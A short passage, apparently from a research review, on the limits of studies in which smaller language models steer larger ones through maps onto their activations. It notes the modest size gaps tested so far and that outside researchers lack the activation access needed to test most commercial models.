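Most of the size gaps tested are also modest. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-2 small, while Shao and colleagues covered at most an eightfold increase and Armstrong and colleagues about 70-fold. Bello and colleagues left open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, and the later success from 1 billion to 70 billion covers only part of that gap. Outside researchers cannot run the test on most commercial models, because fitting a map requires access to the larger model's activations.
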